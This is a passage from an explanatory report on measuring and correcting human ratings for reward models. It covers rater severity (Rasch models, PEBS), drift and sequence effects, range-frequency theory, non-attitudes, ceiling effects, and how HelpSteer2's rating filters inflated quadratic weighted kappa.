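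Riley and colleagues recommend z-scores only weakly. They simulated many small evaluations from a large set of ratings and measured how often repeating an evaluation gave the same ranking. Z-scores helped most in evaluations that didn't follow their other recommendations, chiefly that the same rater should score every system's output for a given input. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) still follows their recommendation to standardise scores.

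Standardising also causes a problem for a reward model that should return absolute scores, because a z-score of 0 means "average for this rater" and no longer "helps in part but misses the overall goal". A developer can convert z-scores back to the original scale with the mean and standard deviation of all ratings, but the result is still relative to the responses each rater happened to see.

### Rasch models from educational testing

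Examination boards have long had to deal with severe and lenient markers. Their usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, in which a facet is anything that affects a rating, such as the essay, the marker or the criterion. For a single criterion, the model is:

`log(P(k) / P(k-1)) = quality - severity_j - threshold_k`

P(k) is the probability that rater j gives rating k, and threshold_k is the difficulty of moving to k from the level below. Severity has the opposite sign from a_j, so a higher value means a stricter rater. With several criteria, the model also subtracts a difficulty for each.

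Take a response with a quality of 1 and thresholds of -2, -1, 0.5 and 1.5 for the ratings from 1 to 4. The model gives these probabilities for a rater of average severity and for a rater who is one unit stricter:

| Rating | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity 0 | 0% | 4% | 26% | 43% | 26% | 2.9 |
| Severity 1 | 2% | 17% | 46% | 28% | 6% | 2.2 |

In practice, the software estimates quality, severity and thresholds together from the ratings. It can then report a "fair average", the rating that a rater of average severity would be expected to give, here 2.9. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) uses fair averages for essays by language learners. Unlike a z-score, a fair average is on the original scale, but its meaning depends on the pool of raters, because if the whole pool is lenient, the corrected scores are lenient as well.

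Versions of the model vary in how much they allow raters to differ. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses one set of thresholds for everyone, so raters can differ only in severity. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) uses separate thresholds for each rater, so raters can also differ in how much of the scale they use. A rater whose thresholds lie far apart gives mostly middle ratings.

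Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied their correction for differences between raters to 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had collected for summaries of news articles. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models, on scales from 1 to 7. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also tended to give scores near the middle of the scale. By raw average score, the model T5 ranked above every other language model. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries.

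Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call this a proof of concept, and there are reasons to doubt the new ranking. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a severe rater should have lowered every source's average by about the same amount. They also fitted the model separately for each source because they could not estimate a version that covered all sources at once. Each fit sets its own zero point, so quality estimates from different fits are comparable only if something links their scales.

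The standard model also assumes that all raters are equally consistent and that each rater's severity stays the same throughout. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) describes extensions that relax such assumptions. Sachdeva and Boudol defend the older practice of keeping the model fixed. They see a poor fit as evidence of a problem with the raters, the questions or the concept of the quality being rated, which a more flexible model would hide.

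### PEBS and raters with few ratings

Correcting for each rater separately requires enough ratings from each one. Someone who has rated only six responses may look severe just because those six were poor. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) handles this with shrinkage, which moves each rater's estimated correction towards the average rater's, and does so more strongly for raters with fewer ratings.

The method, per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, leaves the reward model unchanged. It fits the simple model from the start of this section to each rater, using the reward model's score in place of true quality. It then combines the rater's own estimates with those for the whole population, separately for the shift and the slope:

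`weight = T / (T + V)`

`final estimate = weight × own estimate + (1 - weight) × population estimate`

T is the variance of the true values between raters, and V is the variance of the sampling error in this rater's own estimate. V falls as the rater rates more responses.

Raj tested the method on PRISM, a public dataset in which people from 75 countries talked with chatbots and rated the responses from 0 to 100. The test covered 1,394 people with between 6 and 144 ratings each. The shift varied between raters with a standard deviation of about 11 points, while the noise in a single rating had a standard deviation of 23.5. Those figures imply the following treatment of a rater who appears to score 12 points lower than average:

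| Ratings by this person | Weight on own estimate | Estimated shift |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.56 | -6.7 |
| 20 | 0.81 | -9.7 |
| 100 | 0.95 | -11.5 |

Raj then predicted ratings that the fitting had not used. The error below is the square root of the mean squared error:

| Correction | Error (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| One shift and slope for everyone | 25.52 |
| Separate shift and slope for each rater | 23.73 |
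| PEBS | 23.33 |

PEBS reduces the error by 8.58% compared with a single correction for everyone. The gain is reliable but modest, and an error of 23 points remains. Correcting only the shift reduces the error by 7.46%, and correcting only the slope reduces it by 0.74%, so on this dataset severity matters far more than spread. The gain falls to 7.55% when PEBS predicts later ratings from earlier ones, and to 5.88% when it predicts ratings in an unseen conversation. On the unseen-conversation test, P-GenRM, a rival method that groups users into learned types, reduces the error by 8.13%.

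Overall, the correction helped 71.9% of raters and hurt 28.1%. It works better than the single correction once a person has given five ratings, but worse when they have given only about three.

PEBS also does not change rankings, because adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number cannot alter how one rater's scores order the responses. The reward model picked the preferred response in 68.34% of pairs both before and after the correction. A benchmark such as RewardBench would therefore show no benefit, even if the scores had become more accurate.

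Ratings with few levels are a harder case. On MultiPref, a dataset of preferences on a five-point scale, Raj's formula predicted a gain of 17.96%, but the actual gain was 0.47%. Raj attributes the gap to the method's assumption that rater differences are normally distributed, and suggests a different statistical model for ordinal data. HelpSteer's ratings also have five levels, so the PRISM result may not carry over to them.

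### When a correction is possible

Suppose one rater scores the first hundred responses, another scores the next hundred, and the second rater's average is one point lower. The second rater may be stricter, or the second hundred responses may be worse. We can't tell which from the ratings alone, because lowering the second rater's shift by a point and raising the quality of the second hundred responses by a point leaves every predicted rating the same.

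If two raters score the same 20 responses, the difference between their average scores estimates how much more severe one is than the other. Two raters with no responses in common can still be compared through a third rater who shares some responses with each of them. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per response.

Riley and colleagues recommend only one rater per translation, but their goal is to rank systems. When one rater scores all the systems' outputs for an input, that rater's severity cancels out of the comparison. Interpreting absolute scores, however, requires knowing how severe each rater is.

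Random assignment also works, because each rater then receives responses of the same quality on average, but it takes many ratings. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and two raters score 100 random responses each, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 0.14, which is small enough to detect a severity gap of one point but not a gap of 0.1 points.

PRISM participants rated their own conversations, so they did not rate a shared set of responses and were not randomly assigned responses to rate. PEBS therefore relies on the reward model to make their ratings comparable. If the reward model underrates good answers to a certain kind of question, people who ask that kind of question will look lenient.

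Several people rated each HelpSteer2 response, but the public data does not identify them, so outside researchers cannot estimate how harshly each person rates. Raj's experiments on HelpSteer2 treat the five attributes as if they were five raters, so they do not measure differences between people. Dong and colleagues hope that SteerLM's predicted scores can calibrate raters without estimates of each rater's severity.

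### Scale habits and real disagreement

A correction for severity assumes that the shift is only a habit. Suppose two raters score ten responses that give medical advice. One gives each response a 3. The other gives each a 1 because they believe a chatbot should not give medical advice. The rater model would estimate a shift of -2 for the second rater and correct each 1 to a 3, which removes the objection from the data.

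If one rater scores medical answers lower than another does, but both score cooking advice the same, the low medical scores are not due to general severity. A Rasch model can include a term for severity that varies by topic. Sachdeva and Boudol use such a term to test whether a rater's severity depends on which group a hateful comment targets. But a rater who finds all chatbot answers too confident would give low scores on every topic, just as a severe rater would, and only the rater's reasons could distinguish the two cases.

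Some disagreements between raters have no correct answer. Knowles and Lo note that a translation that is ideal in one dialect may be an error in another.

Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or fluency in English could explain the differences in PRISM raters' estimated shifts and slopes. Only the link between gender and the shift remained significant after correcting for the number of tests, and it explained less than 2% of the variance. A developer therefore cannot replace individual corrections with group ones. The differences could still reflect values rather than just habits, because people can hold different values for reasons that a demographic survey does not record. Raj attributes most of the variation in slopes to differences in values, not to noise in the ratings.

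This matters more when a developer removes the shifts and slopes to produce one label for everyone than when PEBS predicts how a particular person would rate a response, since the prediction keeps that person's shift and slope. Even then, shrinkage pulls the predictions for people with few ratings towards the majority, and Raj recommends checking its effect on minority raters.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, argue against reducing people's preferences to a single score. They train a small set of reward models to match the split among annotators. If 70% of annotators prefer one response, reward models with 70% of the total weight should score it higher. The method needs no rater identities, and because it uses comparisons, a rater's severity cannot distort it. However, it counts an accidental choice the same as a sincere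 preference. It also gives up the absolute scale, since matching the split depends only on which response each reward model scores higher.

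## Why one rater's scores drift

The rater model in the last section gives each person a fixed shift and slope, but real raters are less consistent. Someone who gives a response a 3 on Monday may give the same response a 2 on Friday, for at least four reasons.

When a rater scores the same response differently the second time, they may have made a random error. Their standard may have drifted, so that they now score everything, for example, about a point lower. The context may have differed, for example because the response came after several excellent ones the second time. Or the rater may never have had a settled opinion of the response and made up a new one each time.

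In the rater model, random error is noise, drift over time changes the shift, and context can change both the shift and the slope. A missing opinion does not fit the model, in which the rater always perceives some quality to report. Averaging many ratings reduces random error, and a developer can correct for drift by estimating a rater's severity each week, but neither method helps when the rater has no opinion.

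### What a repeat-rating test can tell apart

The usual check is to show raters some responses a second time and compare the scores. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that raters can't simply recall their first answer. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

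Drift can be measured by the average change between a rater's first and second scores for the same responses. Suppose the rater's random error has a standard deviation of 0.5 on the 0 to 4 scale. The changes then have a standard deviation of 0.71, and their average over 20 repeated responses has a standard error of 0.16. An average drop of 0.5 would be good evidence of drift, but a drop of 0.1 could easily be chance.

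The spread of the changes is harder to interpret, because random error, context and having no opinion all increase it. Researchers can isolate the effect of context by showing the same response once after poor responses and once after strong ones. The effect of having no opinion is harder to isolate. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that simply repeating the rating cannot distinguish a rater who has no opinion from one who forms a real but different opinion each time.

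A rater can also pass the test with useless ratings. Someone who gives every response a 3 is perfectly consistent, and so is someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "polite".

### Repeat ratings of language-model outputs

The few studies that repeat human judgements of language-model outputs are small. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators used a five-point scale to rate how similar two responses were, then rated some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. Out of 24 repeats, they gave the same score 16 times for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. No score moved by more than one point. Quality may be harder to judge consistently than similarity, though.

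*How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026) covers quality ratings of narration that describes what happens on screen. It measures consistency with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For overall quality, the Italian annotator agreed with their own earlier ratings with a kappa of 0.72, and the German annotator with a kappa of 0.80. They were less consistent about what was wrong with a description. Kappa was at least 0.56 for ungrammatical language, but only 0.29 for poor descriptions of characters and 0.04 for gaps in context. A rater's overall scores can therefore be fairly stable even when their reasons for them change.

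Pairwise comparisons also change. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared chatbot responses to their own questions and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better", but with so few comparisons this gap could be due to chance. When their answers changed, they may sometimes have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other response.

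A rater's judgements can also be inconsistent within a single sitting. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back to talk with four models side by side, then rank the models and rate them from 0 to 100. The top-rated model was also the top-ranked one in only 68.8% of trials. The participants' general views looked far more stable. When shown a description of good AI behaviour that they had written two years earlier, 92.0% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Agreeing with your own words is easier than reproducing a score, but the contrast suggests that people can have lasting preferences and still apply them inconsistently to particular responses.

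### How many levels people can identify

Experiments with simple stimuli help explain why absolute scores are unstable. In an absolute identification task, a person might hear tones at ten loudness levels, one at a time, and try to name the level of each. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller drew attention to how poorly people do this, even when they can easily tell neighbouring tones apart.

Psychologists measure performance on the task in bits. Perfect identification of N equally likely levels transmits log2(N) bits, so two levels need 1 bit and eight levels need 3. Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005), in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, list the limits that earlier experiments found. The last column below converts some of these limits into the number of levels that a person could identify perfectly:

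| What people judged | Limit in bits | Equivalent levels |
|---|---|---|
| Saltiness | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Loudness | 1.9 to 2.2 | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Pitch | 1.6 to 2.3 | 3.0 to 4.9 |
| Hue | 3.1 to 3.5 | 8.6 to 11.3 |

Adding more levels does not raise the limit, and spacing them further apart barely helps once people can tell neighbours apart. A scale from 0 to 4 needs 2.32 bits, about the most anyone achieved with pitch, so a finer scale might not give much more information about quality. The comparison is loose, because the tones varied in only one respect while responses vary in many, and annotators also have written definitions of each level.

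People judge more accurately at the two ends of a range than in the middle, partly because an error at the end can go in only one direction. If the same holds for rating responses, scores for useless and excellent responses should be steadier than scores for those in between.

### Anchoring on the previous item

In every absolute identification experiment Stewart and colleagues know of in which people made mistakes, earlier items strongly affected their answers. People answer as if the current item were closer to the previous one than it is, which psychologists call assimilation. Items further back have a weaker effect in the opposite direction, called contrast. Assimilation grew when researchers made lines dimmer and showed them more briefly, so people seem to rely more on the previous item when the current one is hard to judge.

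Stewart and colleagues explain these effects with a relative judgement model, in which people have no lasting memory of what each level is like. People instead judge how far the current item differs from the previous one, then combine this with the previous item's correct label, which the experimenter has just given them.

Annotators usually receive no such feedback. If they judged responses the same way, they would have to start from their own last rating, and mistakes would carry forward. A rater who wrongly gave a 3 to a response that deserved a 2 would give a 4 to the next response if it was one level better. However, one experiment that Stewart and colleagues review is evidence against this explanation, because people's answers moved towards the previous item but not towards their own previous answer.

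Psychologists also dispute the model itself. Brown, Marley and Lacouture objected in *Is absolute identification always relative?* (2007) that it predicts people's choices but not how long they take. They also found that accuracy rose after large jumps between items, and argued that the model could not predict this without getting other effects wrong. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that the model does predict the rise but underestimates its size. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* presents two later experiments as evidence against relative judgement. The dispute is about the cause of sequence effects, whose existence is not in doubt.

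Choosing a rating is more like sorting items into categories than naming one of ten tones. In *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli*, Stewart, Brown and Chater found that preceding items also strongly affect how people categorize the current one.

An item's position in a session also affects its score. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) had 240 workers score five items, using each of the 120 possible orders twice. The two worst items got lower scores when they came later, while the best item got somewhat higher ones. Workers probably score cautiously at first, in case more extreme items are coming, and use more of the scale once they know the range. In the rater model, this would mean that their slope increases during the session. Five items are too few to show fatigue, and evidence on drift over weeks of annotation is scarce.

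*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one annotator, when rating how subjective texts were, noticed that they tended to give lower scores after several highly subjective texts in a row. Each annotator saw the texts in a different random order, so this effect of context may have added to their disagreements. Random order stops context from consistently favouring one kind of text, but the effect remains as extra random error.

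### Range-frequency theory

Sequence effects concern the last few items. Range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci developed in the 1960s, describes how ratings depend on the whole set. It says that people compromise between two habits. One is to divide the range from the worst item to the best into equal steps, and the other is to use each rating about equally often. The formula is:

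`judgement = w × position in range + (1 - w) × rank`

An item's position in range is its distance above the worst item, divided by the distance from the worst to the best. Its rank is the share of the other items that it beats. Both run from 0 to 1, and w is the weight on position in range. According to *Theories of Contextual Judgement*, experiments suggest that w is about 0.5.

Suppose a rater sees 11 responses, including one with a quality of 50 on some underlying scale from 0 to 100. The table shows how the theory predicts its rating in two batches:

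| | Ordinary batch | Stronger batch |
|---|---|---|
| Worst and best quality | 20 and 70 | 45 and 70 |
| Position in range | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Other responses it beats | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Rank | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Judgement with w = 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Rating from 0 to 4 | 2.8 | 0.6 |

The rating falls by more than half the scale, although neither the response nor the rater's taste has changed. A regression reward model has no information about which batch a rating came from, so if it trained on both ratings, its best prediction would be 1.7, which is wrong for both batches.

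In practice the fall should be smaller, because raters remember responses from earlier batches and have guidelines. A rater who remembers that a 0 means "useless" will hesitate to give one to a decent response, even when the rest of the batch is better.

Mellers and Birnbaum (1983) applied the theory to a task closer to rating responses, in which people judged the overall performance of hypothetical students from their exam scores. The literature review in *contextual effects in salary satisfaction* reports strong evidence that rank affects related judgements, and warns against drawing conclusions from studies too weak to detect the effect.

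If a rater sees two responses to one prompt and judges them only against each other, the theory predicts that the better one will always get a 4 and the worse one a 0, however good or bad both are. Nobody rates like that, but a mild form of this effect would help explain why average ratings in HelpSteer2 hardly differ between prompts.

### Ratings without a settled opinion

Political scientists have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. As Ghafouri and colleagues recount, a 1964 study by Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Researchers call answers given without an opinion non-attitudes. A constructed preference is slightly different, because the person weighs real considerations but does so on the spot, and may weigh them differently next time.

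Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful a prompt was from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum similarity of prompts | 0.90 | 0.70 |
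| Pairs compared | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Inconsistent share for the median annotator | 56.4% | 36.7% |

The 15-point threshold is too low to rule out ordinary random error. Ghafouri and colleagues chose it because it is about one standard deviation of the changes in a person's scores. If those changes were normally distributed around zero, about 32% of pairs would reach the threshold even if no opinions were missing.

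Another problem with the PRISM figures is that pairs were matched by prompt, so their responses could differ. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses, and 44 of those also came from the same model. The median of 56.4% seems to come from a much larger set, since an appendix reports 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of them inconsistent. PRISM participants rated up to four models' responses to their opening prompt, so this larger set probably includes many pairs of competing responses to the same prompt, which people have good reason to score differently.

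The 44 identical cases are better evidence. Their scores differed by 15 to 90 points, averaging 35. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues judged 25 of the cases to be non-attitudes, mostly on greetings and simple facts, and 14 to be constructed preferences. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, and may have seen it as balanced once and evasive the other time.

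These cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often, because Ghafouri and colleagues do not report how many identical pairs received similar scores. The PRISM interface may also have exaggerated the changes. Participants moved a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" without seeing a number, and *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) reports that scores bunched at 1, 50 and 100. Someone who treats the slider as three levels moves a score by about 50 points each time they change their mind. In later turns, participants rated two samples from the same model, so some of the identical responses may have appeared side by side rather than on separate occasions.

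Three of the seven prompt pairs in PluriHarms made essentially the same request in different words, as judged by a single researcher, and 16.7% of annotators' ratings on these pairs differed by more than 30 points. For two questions about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of annotators changed their score by more than 30 points, but the averages were almost equal at 48.2 and 49.3. The individual changes cancelled out, as random error would. For two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, so the difference in wording shifted scores in a common direction. One request was about ignoring alarms and the other about suppressing automatic shutdown, and some annotators may have seen a real difference.

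Ghafouri and colleagues also measured how much each annotator's scores varied within a harm theme, such as privacy, compared with random groups of that person's scores. The more consistent half of annotators rated harm 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes harm ratings too lenient. But an annotator who scores nearly every prompt in a harmful theme at 100 will show little variation within that theme, so strict annotators may look consistent only because they are strict.

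The main text reports that filtering out the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The appendix instead reports 17 reversals when samples of five were drawn only from the more consistent half and 11 when they were drawn only from the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering improves a reward model. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, so their concern applies less to factual errors than to contested questions of values.

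### Ratings near the ceiling

A ceiling effect occurs when so many responses earn the top rating that the scale no longer separates them. The average coherence rating rose from 3.30 out of 4 in HelpSteer to 3.64 in HelpSteer2, whose responses came from stronger language models. Because ratings are whole numbers, at least 64% of the HelpSteer2 ratings were 4s, compared with at least 30% in HelpSteer. The datasets also used different prompts and rating procedures, so better models may not explain the whole rise.

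The same effect appears in SummEval, a dataset of rated news summaries. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that people gave the top score of 5 in 89% of ratings for factual consistency and 88% for fluency, but only 25% for coherence. When scores cluster at the top, repeat ratings also look more reliable than they are. Someone who assigned consistency scores at random, in the same proportions as the SummEval raters, would give the same score twice about 80% of the time.

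As models improve, raters who stick to the written definitions give more and more responses a 4, and the ratings stop distinguishing good responses from excellent ones. If raters instead become more demanding, as range-frequency theory predicts, the ratings spread out again, but a 4 in new data represents higher quality than a 4 in old data. A reward model trained on both then learns from scores that mean different things.

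Raters can avoid the ceiling by holding back the top score, but this wastes part of the scale. The Italian annotator in *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* never gave the maximum five stars, even to descriptions written by people.

### What pair comparisons escape

Slow drift cancels out when a rater compares two responses, just as severity does. Range-frequency theory predicts that the rest of the batch cannot reverse a preference, since the better response always has the higher position in the range and the higher rank. A forced choice also avoids the ceiling effect.

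The experiments with tones also favour comparisons. Stewart and colleagues describe how people could tell two neighbouring stimuli apart almost perfectly when the set contained only those two, but identified them much less accurately in a larger set.

Context can still affect how strong a preference seems, because "slightly better" and "much better" are levels on a scale too. After several pairs of nearly equal responses, a moderate difference may look large.

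Asking raters to compare responses does not remove random error or give them an opinion they lack. *Aligning to Illusions* describes a direct test in which 50 people chose the better of two AI responses and researchers then secretly swapped some of the choices.

In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of their swaps. This suggests that many of the choices were not firmly held, though it does not prove that they were arbitrary, since people may forget which response they picked or be too polite to object.

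Order effects also remain. A rater may favour the response on the left or the one they read first, and Stewart and colleagues note that assimilation to earlier items also occurs when people judge relative intensity. Kirk and colleagues randomised the positions of their four models for this reason. They found much stronger position biases in a language model simulating the participants than in the participants themselves.

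A rater who sees the same pair of responses in both orders and picks the left-hand one each time is choosing by position. Randomising the order keeps this bias from favouring one model over another, but each choice based on position still adds random error to the training data.

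## Measuring and raising agreement between raters

Severity, drift and random error all lead people to score the same response differently. Wang and colleagues measured their combined effect on agreement in HelpSteer2 with quadratic weighted kappa, which rose from 0.465 to 0.791 for helpfulness during the project. Some of the rise came from discarding ratings that disagreed, though more careful rating may also have contributed.

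### Quadratic weighted kappa

To calculate kappa for two raters, take the difference between their scores for each response, square it, and average the squares. Squaring makes a difference of four levels count 16 times as much as a difference of one. Kappa then compares this average with what chance would produce:

`kappa = 1 - (observed mean squared difference / mean squared difference expected by chance)`

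The chance figure comes from pairing every score by one rater with every score by the other, including scores for different responses. As with Cohen's kappa, perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. A negative value means the scores are further apart than expected by chance.

Suppose two raters score six responses of mixed quality, then six good ones:

| Response | Mixed set, rater 1 | Mixed set, rater 2 | Good set, rater 1 | Good set, rater 2 | Squared difference in either set |
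|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The mean squared difference is 0.33 in both sets. The difference expected by chance is 3.78 in the mixed set but only 0.44 in the good set, where any two scores are close. Kappa is therefore 0.91 for the mixed set and 0.25 for the good set, although the raters disagreed equally often and by the same amount in both.

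Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2024), in *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, distinguish agreement, which is how close raters' scores are, from reliability, which is how well the scores tell items apart despite errors. Quadratic weighted kappa estimates reliability, though researchers often call it agreement. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners gave the same yes-or-no answer for 53 of 60 eyes. Kappa was only 0.18, because 52 of the 53 shared answers were "yes". In a version of the data where the shared answers were 27 "yes" and 26 "no", kappa was 0.77.

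The spread of scores also helps explain why the final kappa in HelpSteer2 was 0.791 for helpfulness but only 0.428 for coherence. Kappa was low for coherence mainly because nearly every response was coherent, so the scores varied little. If two raters use the scale in the same way, the mean squared difference expected by chance is twice the variance of their scores. The published standard deviations are 1.27 for helpfulness and 0.65 for coherence, so the two kappas imply actual mean squared differences of about 0.7 and 0.5. Both estimates are probably too low, because the standard deviations seem to describe combined labels, which vary less than single ratings. Even so, raters probably disagreed no more about coherence than about helpfulness.

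Kappa also differs from the percentage of matching scores. Vanbelle and colleagues describe two experts who sorted 33 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal, suspicious or pathological. The experts agreed on 69.7% of them and never differed by more than one category. Calculated from the published counts, ordinary kappa, which treats all disagreements alike, is 0.55. Linear weighted kappa, which counts a difference of two levels twice as much as a difference of one, is 0.66, and quadratic weighted kappa is 0.77. *Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters* recommends reporting both weighted versions when some disagreements matter more than others. Wang and colleagues report only the quadratic one.

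### Why agreement is not accuracy

Raters can agree and all be wrong. If all three raters miss a subtle false claim, they may all give the response a 4 for correctness. Wang and colleagues guarded against this in HelpSteer2 by filtering out prompts that contained code, since their raters lacked programming expertise. They also asked raters how confident they were about correctness, and raters could choose the lowest option when they couldn't verify key information.

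Written rules can raise agreement without making raters better judges of quality. Under the HelpSteer2 guidelines, raters were to score a response that declined to answer because the model lacked internet access above one that made up facts. This rule is sensible, but raters would agree just as much if they all followed the opposite one.

### How HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 collected ratings

Wang and colleagues hired the raters for both datasets through the data firm Scale AI, but they changed most of the procedure between the two:

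| | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | About 200 | About 1,000 |
| Raters per response | 1 | 3 to 5 |
| Responses per prompt | 4 | 2 |
| Rating procedure | Each response independently | Both responses in sequence |
| Main source of prompts | Scale AI and templates | Conversations that ChatGPT users shared online |
| Source of responses | One 43-billion-parameter model | Several generations of models, and some people |
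| Average prompt length | 2,492 characters | 713 characters |
| Average response length | 497 characters | 1,493 characters |

Wang and colleagues screened the HelpSteer raters for English proficiency, then gave them a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. But each response received only one rating, so nobody can calculate how well the raters agreed.

For HelpSteer2, three people first rated each response. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2, two more people rated the response. Responses had 3.41 raters on average, so about a fifth of them must have gone to five raters.

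The HelpSteer2 raters scored the two responses to a prompt one after the other. Wang and colleagues found that this helped calibrate the scores, because a response much better than the other should get a much higher score. It may also have made the scores less absolute. Raters who see the same pair see the same contrast, so they may agree on scores they would not have given to either response alone, and kappa includes this agreement.

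### Kappa at three stages

Wang and colleagues report kappa for the initial HelpSteer2 ratings, after a series of improvements, and after a final filter:

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After final filter | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

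The improvements included clearer guidance on difficult cases, such as whether coherence covers earlier turns of a conversation and how to rate helpfulness when the prompt is unclear. Wang and colleagues also kept only the three ratings closest to each other when a response had five. Scale AI put each rating through at least two human reviews and removed ratings from raters it considered untrustworthy and raters who consistently disagreed with others.

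For the final filter, Wang and colleagues dropped both responses to a prompt if the remaining helpfulness ratings for either one differed by more than 2. This removed about 10% of the data.

The final filter changed no one's ratings, so the rise from 0.706 to 0.791 came entirely from selection. The larger rise from 0.465 to 0.706 came from both clearer guidance and selection, and Wang and colleagues don't report how much each contributed.

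The final filter used only helpfulness ratings, and it raised kappa by 0.085 for helpfulness but by just 0.012 for verbosity. The earlier improvements raised kappa for verbosity by 0.194. Choosing the three closest ratings by helpfulness alone would probably not have had such a large effect on verbosity, so clearer guidance or the removal of careless raters probably helped. But Wang and colleagues do not specify whether they chose those ratings by helpfulness or separately for each attribute. If they chose them separately, selection could explain more of the rise.

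Wang and colleagues and Scale AI excluded about half of all ratings. Keeping three ratings per response and then dropping 10% of responses leaves an average of 2.7 ratings for every 3.41 collected, a loss of only 21%. If the 3.41 includes every rating made, more than half of the exclusions came from quality reviews and the removal of raters.

### Selecting ratings that agree

Suppose the first three raters give a response a 0, a 3 and a 3 for helpfulness. These scores differ by more than 2, so two more people rate it, giving it a 1 and a 4. The five ratings average 2.2, which rounds to 2, "helps in part but misses the overall goal". The three closest ratings, 3, 3 and 4, average 3.33, which rounds to 3, "mostly helpful".

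The mean squared difference between pairs of ratings falls from 5.4 to 0.67, and the response passes the final filter. Agreement improves because the calculation now excludes the two people who disliked the response, not because anyone changed their mind or rated more carefully.

The choice of ratings can also be arbitrary. If the five scores are 0, 0, 2, 4 and 4, the lowest three and the highest three are equally close together, but their averages are 0.67 and 3.33.

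In an extreme case, selecting the three closest ratings could produce perfect agreement from ratings that contain no information. Suppose every rater flips a coin and gives a 0 for heads and a 4 for tails. If the first three scores match, they stay. If they don't, two more people flip coins, and at least three of the five scores will match. The three closest ratings always agree perfectly, so kappa is 1.

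Real raters are far better than coin flips, but selection can also greatly affect their kappa. When Wang and colleagues applied similar rules to pair comparisons of the HelpSteer2 responses, kappa rose from 0.489 to 0.843 without any new judgements. The rise for helpfulness ratings was smaller, even across all three stages.

Averaging all the ratings would also give a more reliable label, without removing dissent. If raters' errors are independent, the reliability of an average of n ratings is:

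`reliability = n × kappa / (1 + (n - 1) × kappa)`

With the initial kappa of 0.465, averaging three ratings would give a reliability of 0.72, and averaging five would give 0.81. But an average includes careless ratings, and it can hide a split between people who like a response and people who find it useless.

### Were the discarded ratings mistakes?

Wang and colleagues filtered the ratings because noisy labels can make it harder for a reward model to learn what earns a high score. They chose the limit of 2 points as a compromise between removing noise and keeping data. They accepted that some differences reflect personal preference rather than misunderstanding, but the filter cannot separate the two.

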